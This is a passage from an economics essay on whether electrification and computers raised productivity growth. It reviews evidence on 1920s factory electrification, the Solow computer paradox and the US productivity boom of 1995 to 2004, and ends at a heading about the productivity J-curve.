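Ristuccia and Solomou also examined 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than output in 79 of them. But the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so electricity growth accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in productivity growth across industries. Five years is a short period for a technology whose effects are supposed to take decades. The period also runs from the slump into the recovery, when productivity depended more on how busy factories were than on how they were powered.

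The two sides disagree even about how far Britain had electrified. David and Wright added Japan to the comparison in the revised version of their paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), and argued that latecomers can adopt a mature technology quickly. They thought British factories had nearly caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity used per worker and put the European countries and Japan in the mid-1930s about where the United States had been in 1920. One reason for the gap is that British manufacturers paid around 50 percent more for electricity. Both descriptions can be right if British firms had put motors on most of their machines but ran fewer or smaller machines per worker.

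*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) is the most thorough remeasurement of the American figures. It rebuilds Kendrick's accounts for 1899 to 1941 with 38 industries, adding construction, shops, finance and others that he had not measured separately. It also counts the rising education of workers within each occupation. Kendrick had allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for this. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. Counting the additional education raises the estimated growth of labor quality from 0.3 to 0.8 percent a year and lowers estimated TFP growth from 1.7 to 1.3 percent.

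They then attributed just under 40 percent of the TFP growth to the "great inventions" of the period: electricity, the combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. That figure, however, mostly covers industries that supplied those technologies or were built on them, such as electric utilities and carmakers. It would not include the gain at a furniture factory that produced a quarter more after installing motors, which is the kind of gain David had in mind.

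To look for spillovers, Bakker and colleagues ran a regression like David's. They tested whether manufacturing industries that added more electric motor capacity per hour worked had a larger increase in TFP growth, first for 1919 to 1929 and then for 1929 to 1941. They concluded that spillovers from electricity and the other great inventions did not drive productivity growth, but warned that economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers. By their own estimates, the effect could still have been sizeable in the 1930s, when including spillovers raises the possible share of the great inventions from 45 to 55 percent.

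Bakker and colleagues give the credit to America's openness to creative destruction, the replacement of old firms and methods by better ones. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), takes the same view. He notes that TFP growth in the 1920s was spread widely across the economy, and thinks tolerance for creative destruction explains this better than electrification or the car. David and Wright use almost the same fact to argue for electricity. One would expect growth in many industries at once from a technology that all of them use, but also from strong competition in all of them.

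The timing is evidence that electricity explains at least part of the jump in factory productivity in 1919, after thirty years of slow growth. Americans' tolerance of creative destruction does not explain the jump, because it did not suddenly increase that year, but it may explain why American firms gained more from the new motors than European firms did. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas proposed a third explanation, the scientific advance of the late nineteenth century, but it rests on their flawed patent test.

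The economic historian Alexander Field, who doubted that general-purpose technology is a useful category, argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. Using Kendrick's data, he estimated that TFP in the private nonfarm economy grew 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. He later raised the estimate to 2.8 percent, arguing that 9.9 percent of workers were still unemployed in 1941 and that firms with idle equipment look less productive than they are.

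Bakker and colleagues reject both the original figure and the correction. Their estimate for the private economy, including farms, is 1.9 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.2 percent from 1960 to 1973. Against the correction, they point out that unemployment in 1941 was only 6 percent according to later estimates, which do not count people on government relief work as unemployed. Pay was also rising by more than 10 percent a year, which is hard to reconcile with a slack economy.

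Although the 1930s began with the Depression, TFP in the private economy as a whole grew faster than in the 1920s. It grew much more slowly in manufacturing, but shops, other services and farms contributed more of the growth. According to Ristuccia and Solomou, Field accepts that electricity helped factories a lot in the 1920s, but credits a wider set of innovations for growth over the interwar years as a whole. That division seems about right, because factory electrification is a good explanation only for productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1920s.

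### A quarter of the economy

Manufacturing produced only about a quarter of the output of the private economy. In Kendrick's figures, TFP rose over the 1920s by 76 percent in manufacturing, or 5.8 percent a year, but by only about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole, or 2.0 percent a year. A quarter of 5.8 percent is about 1.5 points, so manufacturing supplied nearly three-quarters of the total, which agrees with the share Bakker and colleagues found. The rest of the economy supplied about half a point. On farms, TFP rose by only 14 percent over the decade.

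The effect of electric motors was even smaller. If David was right that they accounted for half of a 5-point acceleration, they added about 2.5 points to annual TFP growth in manufacturing. This was about 0.6 points a year for the whole private economy, or a gain of around 6 percent by the end of the decade. The estimate excludes electricity's effects in mines, homes and streetcars. On the 10-centimeter chart of 150 years of income per person, a 6 percent gain would lift the curve by about 2 millimeters. In its best twenty years in Britain, steam added 0.38 points a year, or about 8 percent in total.

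The surge in factory productivity growth did not last either. According to figures that David and Wright cite, TFP growth in manufacturing fell from 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s to about 2 percent between 1929 and 1937. The Depression was part of the reason, since few firms were building new plants. But removing line shafts was also a one-time gain, and by 1929 motors already supplied 78 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

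## Why were computers missing from the productivity statistics?

American businesses began buying computers in the 1950s, and by the mid-1980s banks, offices and factories across the country had them. Productivity growth had meanwhile slowed. Robert Solow, who had worked out growth accounting thirty years earlier, pointed this out in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow 1987), his review of *Manufacturing Matters* in the *New York Times Book Review* of July 12, 1987. In the book, Stephen Cohen and John Zysman argued that programmable machines had revolutionized manufacturing, and said they did not need to show any change in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out, since productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. He wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists named the puzzle the Solow paradox, and they have since revived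 the phrase for AI.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reports that US output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 percent a year afterwards, while TFP growth fell from 1.9 to 0.2 percent. It also reports that the computing power in use grew more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s.

Growth slowed in the 1970s, when computers were still less than 1 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings. They were too few to have caused the slowdown, which the economist Zvi Griliches called a problem, "but not a computer problem". A separate puzzle is why billions of dollars of computers did so little to speed growth up again.

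### Too few computers

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, applied growth accounting to computers in US private nonfarm business from 1970 to 1992. The method needs the share of income that computers earn, which nobody records, so they estimated it. They assumed that a dollar spent on a computer earned the same return as a dollar spent on any other equipment, about 12 cents a year, plus another 24 cents to cover the computer's rapid loss of value as it became obsolete.

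On that assumption, computers earned 0.6 percent of income on average. The quality-adjusted stock of computers grew by 27.6 percent a year, so computers added 0.006 × 27.6 = 0.17 percentage points to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel calculated the contribution year by year and got 0.16. Output grew by 2.77 percent a year, of which all other capital contributed one percentage point. About two-thirds of computers' income went to replacing obsolete machines, so they contributed only 0.06 points to growth in output net of depreciation.

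The stock of computers grew very fast, but in 1993 it made up only 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings. With the stock growing 27.6 percent a year, computers would have had to earn about 1.8 percent of total income to add even half a percentage point a year to economic growth.

Oliner and Sichel also tried assumptions that favored computers. Alan Krueger had found that workers who used a computer earned 10 to 15 percent more, and the share of workers using one rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent between 1984 and 1989. If the whole 15 percent reflected higher productivity, the spread of computers raised output by 0.15 × 12.8 = 1.9 percent in five years, or 0.38 percentage points a year. When they counted software and the pay of computer staff as well as hardware, they got 0.40 points a year for 1987 to 1993. Both figures are well below the slowdown of about 1.5 points.

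*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) gives a rougher calculation. The stock of information technology was then worth about 10 percent of national output. A return of 20 percent a year on that stock would have raised output by 2 percent, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the 30 years the stock took to build up. If the return had been anywhere between −20 and +40 percent, it would still have changed annual growth by only about 0.1 points in either direction, so the national figures could not have shown whether the investment was disastrous or excellent.

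This explanation assumes that computers were worth what firms paid for them, which many people doubted. It also concerns output growth, whereas Triplett thinks Solow must have meant TFP. Cheap computers can raise output per hour through capital deepening without changing TFP in the firms that use them.

Some economists suspected that official price indexes exaggerated how fast computers were improving, since people with much faster machines still typed letters at the same speed. Triplett rejects this argument because the buyer has paid for the extra capacity whether or not the typist needs it. If the critics were right, the computer stock grew more slowly than the statistics showed, and computers contributed even less to growth.

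### Output that is hard to count

In *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Griliches (1994) argued that the gains from computers were real but the statistics missed them. Statisticians can measure output reasonably well in farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities. They do much worse in construction, trade, finance, other services and government, because it is hard to say, for example, how much more a lawyer produced this year than last. The easier-to-measure sectors shrank from 48.7 percent of national output in 1947 to 30.9 percent in 1990, and more than three-quarters of spending on computers went to the rest of the economy, including households and government.

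Cash machines saved customers time, but banks did not usually charge for that, so it did not count as output. According to research that Triplett cites, a withdrawal from a machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a teller, but customers made smaller withdrawals and about twice as many of them, so the bank's costs hardly fell.

Changes in measurement can alter the productivity figures. Until 1986 the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant. Statisticians then introduced a price index that fell by about 15 percent a year, and Griliches reports that this change produced about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s.

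But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if it got worse. The hard-to-measure sectors' share of output rose by about 18 percentage points between 1947 and 1990. If statisticians understated those sectors' growth by one point every year, the error in the national figure would have grown by 0.18 points. The growth of output per hour fell by ten times as much. Triplett adds that the error would have built up gradually, whereas the slowdown was abrupt.

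Better measurement also might not always raise estimates of productivity. One study of banks used a more sensible definition of output and found that their TFP had fallen in a period when the official figures showed output per hour rising sharply. Another, by Kevin Stiroh, found that TFP growth declined in the industries that bought the most computers. These included makers of stone, clay and glass products, whose output is not known to be especially hard to measure. Triplett guessed that mismeasurement helped explain the paradox but was too small to resolve it. Mismeasurement may still have hidden some of what computers contributed.

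### Gains at other firms' expense, and wasted money

Brynjolfsson took two less comforting explanations seriously. The first is that a computer helps the firm that buys it only by taking business from rivals. For example, a trader who gets the news a second before everyone else makes money that someone else loses. Triplett cites a 1992 study of the stock market by Timothy Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul, who concluded that better information changed who received the gains without increasing the total.

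This would explain why managers kept buying computers while national productivity stagnated. But it implies that the buyers themselves did well, and early studies of individual firms mostly did not find that. Gary Loveman examined 60 business units over five years and estimated that information technology added about nothing to their output. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that the last dollar manufacturers spent on it returned about 80 cents.

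The second explanation is that firms managed the technology badly, buying computers they did not need or using them to create slack. In a study of 138 medical supply wholesalers, the heaviest users of computers tended to be either very good or very bad performers, which suggests that computers magnified whatever the managers were already doing. Triplett quotes a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion, and mentions a failed Internal Revenue Service project that cost more than $3 billion.

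Waste on this scale was surely part of the explanation. But mismanagement gives little basis for predicting the future. If firms had used good machines badly, they could expect large gains once they learned to use them well, and they should have bought more. If the machines were less useful than managers had hoped, firms had already bought too many. Triplett remarked that research on the question did not go much beyond the insights of the office comic strip Dilbert.

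### Time and reorganization

Paul David's parallel with electricity suggested that the gains would come once firms had reorganized their work around computers. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this idea on individual firms. Their first study, an early version of which was titled *Is information systems spending productive?*, used five annual surveys of large US firms, with 1,121 observations from 1987 to 1991. They estimated that computers returned 81 percent a year before depreciation, more than double the 37 percent that Oliner and Sichel had assumed. However, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 40 to about 120 percent, and its lower end was close to an ordinary return.

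The second study is more informative because it follows changes over time. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) combined company accounts with a survey that itemized the computer equipment at about 25,000 sites. The resulting data cover 1987 to 1994 and include about 600 large firms that together produced roughly 15 percent of US output.

They first calculated each firm's TFP growth, leaving computers out of the inputs, and then estimated how much it rose with growth in the firm's computer stock. Computers cost these firms about 1 percent of the value the firms produced, so if computers returned only what they cost, a firm with 10 percent more of them should have produced about 0.1 percent more.

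That is about what Brynjolfsson and Hitt found over a single year. When they measured changes over longer periods, up to seven years, the estimated effect grew. In one version, the extra output associated with 10 percent more computers rose steadily from 0.09 percent over one year to 0.44 percent over seven. The version published in 2003, which covers 527 firms, puts the contribution over five to seven years at up to five times the one-year figure. They interpret this to mean that computers have their full effect only after firms have changed procedures, trained staff and redesigned jobs, which takes years.

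Case studies fit this account. After one wholesaler installed a computer system to manage its inventory and reorganized how it handled goods, its TFP grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. Its total inventory hardly shrank because it used the system to carry many more products, so anyone who looked only at total inventories would have missed the change. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that firms with both computers and decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off, which makes the mismanagement explanation more precise.

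Measurement error may also explain why the estimated effect of computers grows with the time span. Mistakes in a firm's computer inventory distort a one-year change far more than a seven-year change, so errors alone would make short-run effects look too small. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to correct for this by predicting computer purchases from other things, such as how many of a firm's personal computers were already on a network. The correction raised the estimated effects over one to three years and left those over longer spans about the same, so much of the rise with time disappeared. The corrected estimates are imprecise, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt call the predictors less than ideal. Still, the evidence that computers raised output in these firms is stronger than the evidence that the benefit took seven years to arrive.

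The sample also leaves out most banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users of computers. The largest estimate, a return of five times the cost, is hard to reconcile with growth in the whole economy. Oliner and Sichel put the contribution of computers at 0.21 points a year for 1980 to 1992. Five times that is about 1.05 points. The additional 0.84 points would have to be part of TFP growth, which was only 0.42 points, so everything else that affects TFP would have had to reduce it by 0.42 points a year. A return of twice the cost would fit, but five times is plausible only if much of it was a return on reorganization, whose cost the accounts did not record.

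Triplett doubted the parallel with electricity for another reason. The price of computing power fell more than 2,000-fold in about 45 years, and the price of electricity did not fall nearly as fast in its first decades. Electric power was at first too expensive to replace existing water wheels, so it spread to new uses. Computers replaced old calculating machines almost at once, and as computers became cheaper, people put them to less and less valuable uses. Triplett concluded that the large delayed gain from electricity was not by itself a reason to expect one from computers.

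He is right about the machines, but the factories of the 1920s gained mostly from a new layout, not from cheaper power. Cheaper computers do not make it much quicker to retrain staff or redesign an office, so his objection is weaker against the version of the argument that Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested.

### Counting new things

Triplett sorted the explanations of the paradox into seven groups, and according to the last there is no paradox. The number of new products can rise every year while the rate at which they are introduced stays the same or falls, but many people saw so many new products that they believed productivity must be rising. If an economy has 100 products, of which 10 are new this year, it needs 11 new ones next year and 26 a year after a decade to keep up the same rate.

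Triplett uses grocery stores as an example. The average store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. It added more products in the second period than in the first, but the growth rate fell from about 6 percent a year to about 3.5 percent. Triplett admits that nobody knows whether this holds for inventions in general. But the argument applies directly to Solow's sentence, in which he contrasts a measured slowdown with what "everyone feels" to have been a revolution.

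### What the late 1990s settled

Economists could check these explanations against the rise in productivity growth after 1995. Redistribution fits it worst, because national productivity cannot rise if firms only take business from one another. General mismanagement fits little better, since managers across the economy would all have had to improve at about the same time. Mismeasurement cannot be the main reason computers were missing from the statistics, because official productivity growth rose in the late 1990s even though the output of services was still hard to measure.

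The explanation that holds up best for the 1970s and 1980s is that computers were only a small share of the capital stock. Productivity growth rose when computers stopped being a minor input. Oliner and Sichel noted in 2000 that business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, had increased more than fourfold since 1995. Brynjolfsson had expected this change in 1993, when he wrote that productive computers should soon become noticeable in national output. But in 1994 Oliner and Sichel thought that rapid growth in computer purchases would probably not speed up output growth much, because they expected computers to remain a small share of the capital stock.

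The explanation that computers needed time and reorganization to raise productivity also survived. It and the small-share explanation both predict late gains, so national figures can't distinguish them, but firm-level evidence can. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* argues that information technology was linked to productivity in firms well before the national surge. Ordinary returns could explain such a link without any reorganization, so the case for reorganization depends on returns above the ordinary level.

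In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) doubted that the paradox had been resolved. They compared 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 to see whether output per worker, measured by the price-adjusted value of goods shipped, rose faster in industries that spent a larger share of their investment on computers.

Productivity grew faster in industries that used computers more, by about 10 percent a decade for an industry whose computer share was one standard deviation above the average. But almost all of this came from the industries that make computers. In the 359 others, the advantage peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s and had vanished by 2009. Acemoglu and colleagues also measured the use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries. Productivity grew faster where factories used more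 of these, but only until about 1999.

More surprisingly, they found that from the 1990s on, shipments from the industries that use computers most fell relative to those of other industries. If computers cut costs, these industries should have sold more. Their output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster than shipments. Unmeasured quality improvements can't easily explain the decline, because sales fell behind even without adjusting for prices.

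The comparison covers only manufacturing, while most computers went to services, and it would miss any gain that all industries shared equally. It also does not control for competition from imports, which could have shrunk some of these industries for reasons unrelated to computers. The result is consistent with Oliner and Sichel's original answer. If computers earned an ordinary return on a small share of capital, the industries that used them more would have gained a few percent at most, which would be hard to find after 2001. The result does count against the larger claim that computers set off a lasting surge in the factories that adopted them.

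## What caused the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004, and why did it end?

From 1995 to 2004, US output per hour grew almost twice as fast as over the previous two decades. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, puts average growth in nonfarm business at 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3 percent from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. If the underlying growth rate had been the same before and after 2004, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 percent of the time. Studies using slightly different dates or data put growth during the boom at around 3 percent a year.

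Computers and the chips inside them explain much of the boom, though the share depends on the years compared. Productivity growth also rose in businesses that make neither computers nor chips, then fell by as much after 2004.

### Making computers and using them

In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. Their 2000 paper, *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, applied the same growth accounting to the following years and found a much larger contribution. This time they grouped computer hardware with software and communication equipment, because firms were linking their computers into networks. They also counted both capital deepening in the firms that bought the technology and TFP growth in the firms that made it.

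The stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 36 percent from 1996 to 1999, while its share of income rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. Its contribution to output growth therefore rose from about a quarter of a percentage point a year to 0.6 points. In 1997 a dollar invested in personal computers had to earn about 68 cents a year to cover an ordinary return of 4 cents, depreciation of 30 cents and a loss of 34 cents from falling computer prices.

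Falling prices were also why firms bought so many computers. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) report that computer prices fell by nearly 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, faster than before. Progress in chips had sped up too. Engineers measure this progress by the time needed to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30 percent in each direction, which roughly halves its area. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that this took three years on average until 1993 and about two years afterwards.

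Oliner and Sichel inferred the efficiency of chipmakers from prices. If the price of chips falls steeply while the cost of labor and materials stays the same, chipmakers must be getting more chips from the same inputs, or they would go out of business. Weak demand can also lower prices, and economic crises in Asia and Latin America did reduce demand in 1997 and 1998. But Intel's profit margin averaged 25 percent from 1996 to 1999, up from 20 percent in the early 1990s, which would be unlikely if weak demand were the main reason prices fell. By this method, TFP in chipmaking grew by 45 percent a year in the late 1990s. Chips made up only 0.9 percent of nonfarm business output, but they added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth (0.009 × 45).

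The table compares these results with those of Byrne and colleagues, who extended the accounts to 2012. The first row shows the growth of output per hour in nonfarm business, in percent a year, and the other rows show the contributions to that growth, in percentage points.

| | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 | Oliner and Sichel, 1996–99 | Byrne and colleagues, 1974–95 | Byrne and colleagues, 1995–2004 | Byrne and colleagues, 2004–12 |
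|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.61 | 2.66 | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Information technology capital | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Other capital | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Labor composition | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| TFP in making information technology | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in other businesses | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
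| Installation costs and the business cycle | – | – | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In Oliner and Sichel's figures, productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points, and the production and use of information technology accounts for 0.83 points of that, or about four-fifths. Their own headline figure was two-thirds, because they counted only the chips that went into computers. In the accounts of Byrne and colleagues, which cover the whole boom, growth rose by 1.5 points and information technology accounts for 0.73, or about half. Almost all of the rest came from faster TFP growth in businesses that do not make the technology.

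Economists disagreed most about the contribution of computer hardware. For 1996 to 1998, Oliner and Sichel estimated that it added 0.58 points a year to output growth. Their colleague Karl Whelan got 0.82, because he assumed that old machines stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become useful. Michael Kiley estimated that computers had reduced growth by 0.27 points a year since 1985. In his model, installing new computers disrupts work so much that firms lose more output than their existing computers produce.

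Oliner and Sichel replied that in Kiley's model the cost of training, support and upkeep drops sharply once the surge in computer buying ends, whereas mature computer systems still need a lot of support and upkeep. Their objection seems right about upkeep. Kiley's larger point, that firms give up some output while they install a new technology, is also part of the productivity J-curve model.

### Faster growth in the rest of the economy

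TFP growth outside the technology industries rose by 0.77 percentage points. Growth accounting doesn't explain this rise, so economists looked at individual industries. Kevin Stiroh found in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* that nearly all of the speedup in productivity growth came from industries that made information technology or used it intensively. Computers probably raised productivity where firms used them heavily, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt had found among large companies. But industries that bought many computers may also have been improving for other reasons.

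In a 2001 study, the consulting firm McKinsey traced the speedup to an even smaller group of industries, including retailing and wholesaling, and put more weight on competition and management than on computers alone. Wal-Mart, for example, ran its stores and warehouses more efficiently than other general retailers, which had to copy its methods to survive. The two accounts are compatible, since a chain needs both computers to manage its stock this way and a reason to make such a disruptive change. Economists who study the 1920s have a similar disagreement about electricity and competition.

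Online shopping explains very little of the boom. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of all sales over the internet in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved 10 percent of the cost. The saving comes to $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of the output of nonfarm business. Spread over four years, it added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Spending on information technology slowed after 2000, yet productivity kept growing fast. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) confirmed that the technology was central to the speedup between 1995 and 2000, but found that it mattered less after 2000. They thought that firms had then raised productivity partly by restructuring and cutting costs in response to pressure on profits. A firm that cuts surplus staff gets that gain only once.

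### Was it only a strong economy?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that much of the boom was cyclical. When demand is strong, firms work their staff and machines harder before they hire, so output per hour rises for a while without better technology. After removing this effect, Gordon estimated that trend growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, all of it in the manufacture of computers. On this view, other firms' spending on computers had added nothing to the speedup.

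His estimate for computer makers has held up well. Their output per hour grew by 35.1 percent a year in the late 1990s, up from 25.1 percent, and their share of nonfarm business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 percent. They therefore added about 0.3 points more to annual productivity growth than before (0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1), which is close to Oliner and Sichel's figure.

In October 1999 the government revised the national accounts, and Gordon's estimate of the rise in trend growth went up to 0.5 percentage points. That left a rise of 0.2 points for the rest of the economy, where he had previously found none.

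Later data also suggest that the boom was not mainly cyclical. A cyclical boom should have ended with the 2001 recession, but average growth for 1995 to 2004 was higher than Oliner and Sichel's average for 1996 to 1999, so growth after 1999 cannot have been slow, even allowing for revisions to the data. Byrne and colleagues estimate that changes in how hard firms worked their staff and machines slightly reduced growth over the whole period. Gordon may still have been right that a strong economy inflated the figures for 1998 and 1999.

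### Why it ended

The financial crisis did not start the productivity slowdown, though it may have prolonged it by discouraging investment. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed in 2014 that productivity growth had slowed before the recession that began in December 2007. According to Syverson, Fernald also found that the slowdown was not tied to the bubbles in housing and finance. Gilbert Cette, Fernald and Benoît Mojon found that growth in other rich countries had also slowed before the crisis.

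Growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 percentage points after 2004. Byrne and colleagues attribute 0.86 points of the decline to information technology, 0.84 to TFP in other businesses and 0.06 to slower growth of other capital. Two changes partly offset these losses. Layoffs in the recession fell mostly on less educated workers, which raised the average skill of those still employed, and firms used their workers and equipment somewhat more intensively.

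After 2004, technology contributed less to productivity growth, partly because its prices fell more slowly. Relative to other business prices, chip prices fell by about 26 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, 43 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, and 26 percent a year after that. Computer prices also fell fastest from 1996 to 2004, then fell more slowly than they had before the boom. Falling prices had been the main reason firms kept buying more equipment, so technology capital per hour also grew more slowly.

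Chipmakers had also run into a physical limit. Each generation of smaller chips had run faster, but higher speeds produced more heat than designers could easily remove. In 2006 Intel began to raise speeds more slowly and to put several copies of the processor on each chip instead. Performance on tests that imitate ordinary computer use still improved by about 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2012, more slowly than in the 1990s.

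The official price index made the slowdown in chips look much worse. It showed processor prices falling by about 50 percent a year until 2007 and hardly at all by 2012. Byrne and colleagues thought this was largely an error, because Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of old chips when better ones arrived and was probably selling them at unrecorded discounts. Their own index, based on each chip's price and performance when it first went on sale, fell by 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. In any case, the fall in the official index did not slow until after 2007, so it could not explain a productivity slowdown that began around 2004.

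Much of the industry also left the country. The share of nonfarm business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips in the United States fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. A fast-improving industry adds to national TFP growth in proportion to its size, so the contribution shrank as production moved abroad. American companies that design chips and have them made overseas make this contribution harder to measure, because statisticians often class them as wholesalers.

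None of this explains why TFP growth in the rest of the economy dropped from 0.90 points to 0.06. Gordon argues that the easy gains had run out. For example, once retailers had used computers to track stock and run warehouses more cheaply, that one-time rise in productivity was complete. The economist Tyler Cowen argued more broadly in 2011 that the United States had used up most of the easy innovations of every kind. Others point to the falling rate at which Americans start businesses and change jobs, which could have slowed the spread of good methods.

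Byrne and colleagues considered the more hopeful possibility that growth had paused between the era of the personal computer and the era of smartphones and constant connection. In 2013 their central forecast was 1.8 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent if technology progressed faster. Growth over the 2010s averaged about 1.5 percent, which is closer to Gordon's view. Forecasters had done worse in 2007, when the leading projections averaged 2.3 percent although the slowdown had probably begun three years earlier.

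Gordon's account fits the size and timing of the reversal. But it is an inference from what is left over after economists count everything they can measure, and nobody has shown directly that firms ran out of ways to reorganize around 2004.

### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Productivity growth may not have slowed after 2004. The following years brought smartphones, social networks and free video, which people use for hours a day and pay little for. Output statistics are based on what people pay, so they could have missed much of the benefit. As with the Solow paradox, mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it got worse.

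Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Productivity in nonfarm business grew by 0.711 percent a quarter in the boom and 0.330 percent afterwards. Compounded over 43 quarters, that 0.381-point gap comes to 17.8 percent. His more cautious estimate for the whole economy, which includes government and other sectors that slowed less, was $2.7 trillion in 2015, or about $8,400 for every American. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2017), the published version of the study, raised the total to at least $3 trillion. Syverson tested in four ways whether unrecorded benefits could plausibly be that large.

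He first compared dozens of countries where productivity growth had slowed, and found that the slowdown was no larger where information and communication technology made up a larger share of production or household spending. This test is weaker than it looks, because spending on technology leaves out the free services that the statistics supposedly miss.

He then collected other economists' estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most were less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest, based on a generous value for the time people spend online, was about a third. Even that estimate overstates how much mismeasurement could explain, because the internet was already worth a good deal to users in 2004 and only the increase since then could account for any of the missing output.

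The third test concerned the industries that make and service digital technology. If they had produced all the missing output, their output per hour would have risen by 363 percent in 11 years, or about 15 percent a year. Their true sales growth, adjusted for prices, would have been five times the official figure. Even if they had produced only a third of the missing output, they would have grown several times as fast as the statistics showed.

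Finally, Syverson compared two measures of the economy that should be equal, the total value of what it produces and the total of what people and firms earn. If companies were paying workers to create products and then giving them away, incomes would exceed recorded output. Incomes did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and it came from unusually high profits, while labor income had fallen.

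Syverson did not think any one of these results was decisive, but together they make it very unlikely that measurement error explains most of the slowdown. It could explain a little. Official prices rose slightly faster after 2004 than before, and if all of that difference was an error, it would account for about an eighth of the slowdown.

The boom may also have been overstated. Robert Feenstra and others, cited by Byrne and colleagues, estimated that errors in measuring import and export prices produced about an eighth of the rise in productivity growth after 1995. If those errors later went away, that would explain part of the measured slowdown after 2004.

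### How the boom compares with electrification

Nine years of growth at 1.5 percentage points above the earlier rate leaves output per hour about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The computer boom was about as strong as the earlier booms in Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, but relatively short.

The closest comparison is the surge of the 1920s, which also lasted about a decade. Paul David estimated that electric motors had raised output in the private economy by around 6 percent by 1929. Making and using information technology added 0.73 percentage points a year more to productivity growth during the boom than before it, or about 7 percent over nine years. The computer figure includes capital deepening, while the motor figure counts only TFP in factories, so the two gains are less similar than they look. Both figures also leave out gains the technology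 may have caused in other businesses, which could be as large as the ones economists can trace.

Byrne and colleagues report Syverson's observation that during electrification, productivity growth rose for about a decade, slowed, and then rose again. This is a reason to doubt that the gains from computers were exhausted when the boom ended, but it is weak evidence that another wave would follow, since it rests on one earlier technology.

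Computers raised the level of output per hour during the boom but did not lastingly raise its growth rate. Output per hour grew by 1.56 percent a year both from 1974 to 1995 and from 2004 to 2012.

Syverson's more cautious figures for the whole economy imply that productivity grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster during the boom than after it. Over nine years, that adds up to about 12 percent. On the 10-centimeter chart of 150 years of income per person, this would raise the curve by about 4 millimeters, well under half the size of the dip in the Depression.

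Even that overstates how far the boom took productivity above its long-run path, because the boom followed two slow decades. According to Byrne and colleagues, output per hour has grown by about 2¼ percent a year since 1889. From 1974 to 1995 it grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly, which left it roughly 14 percent below the long-run path. The boom made up about half of the shortfall, but most of that gain was gone by 2012, when output per hour was about 12 percent below the path.

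## What is the productivity J-curve, and how good is the evidence for it?

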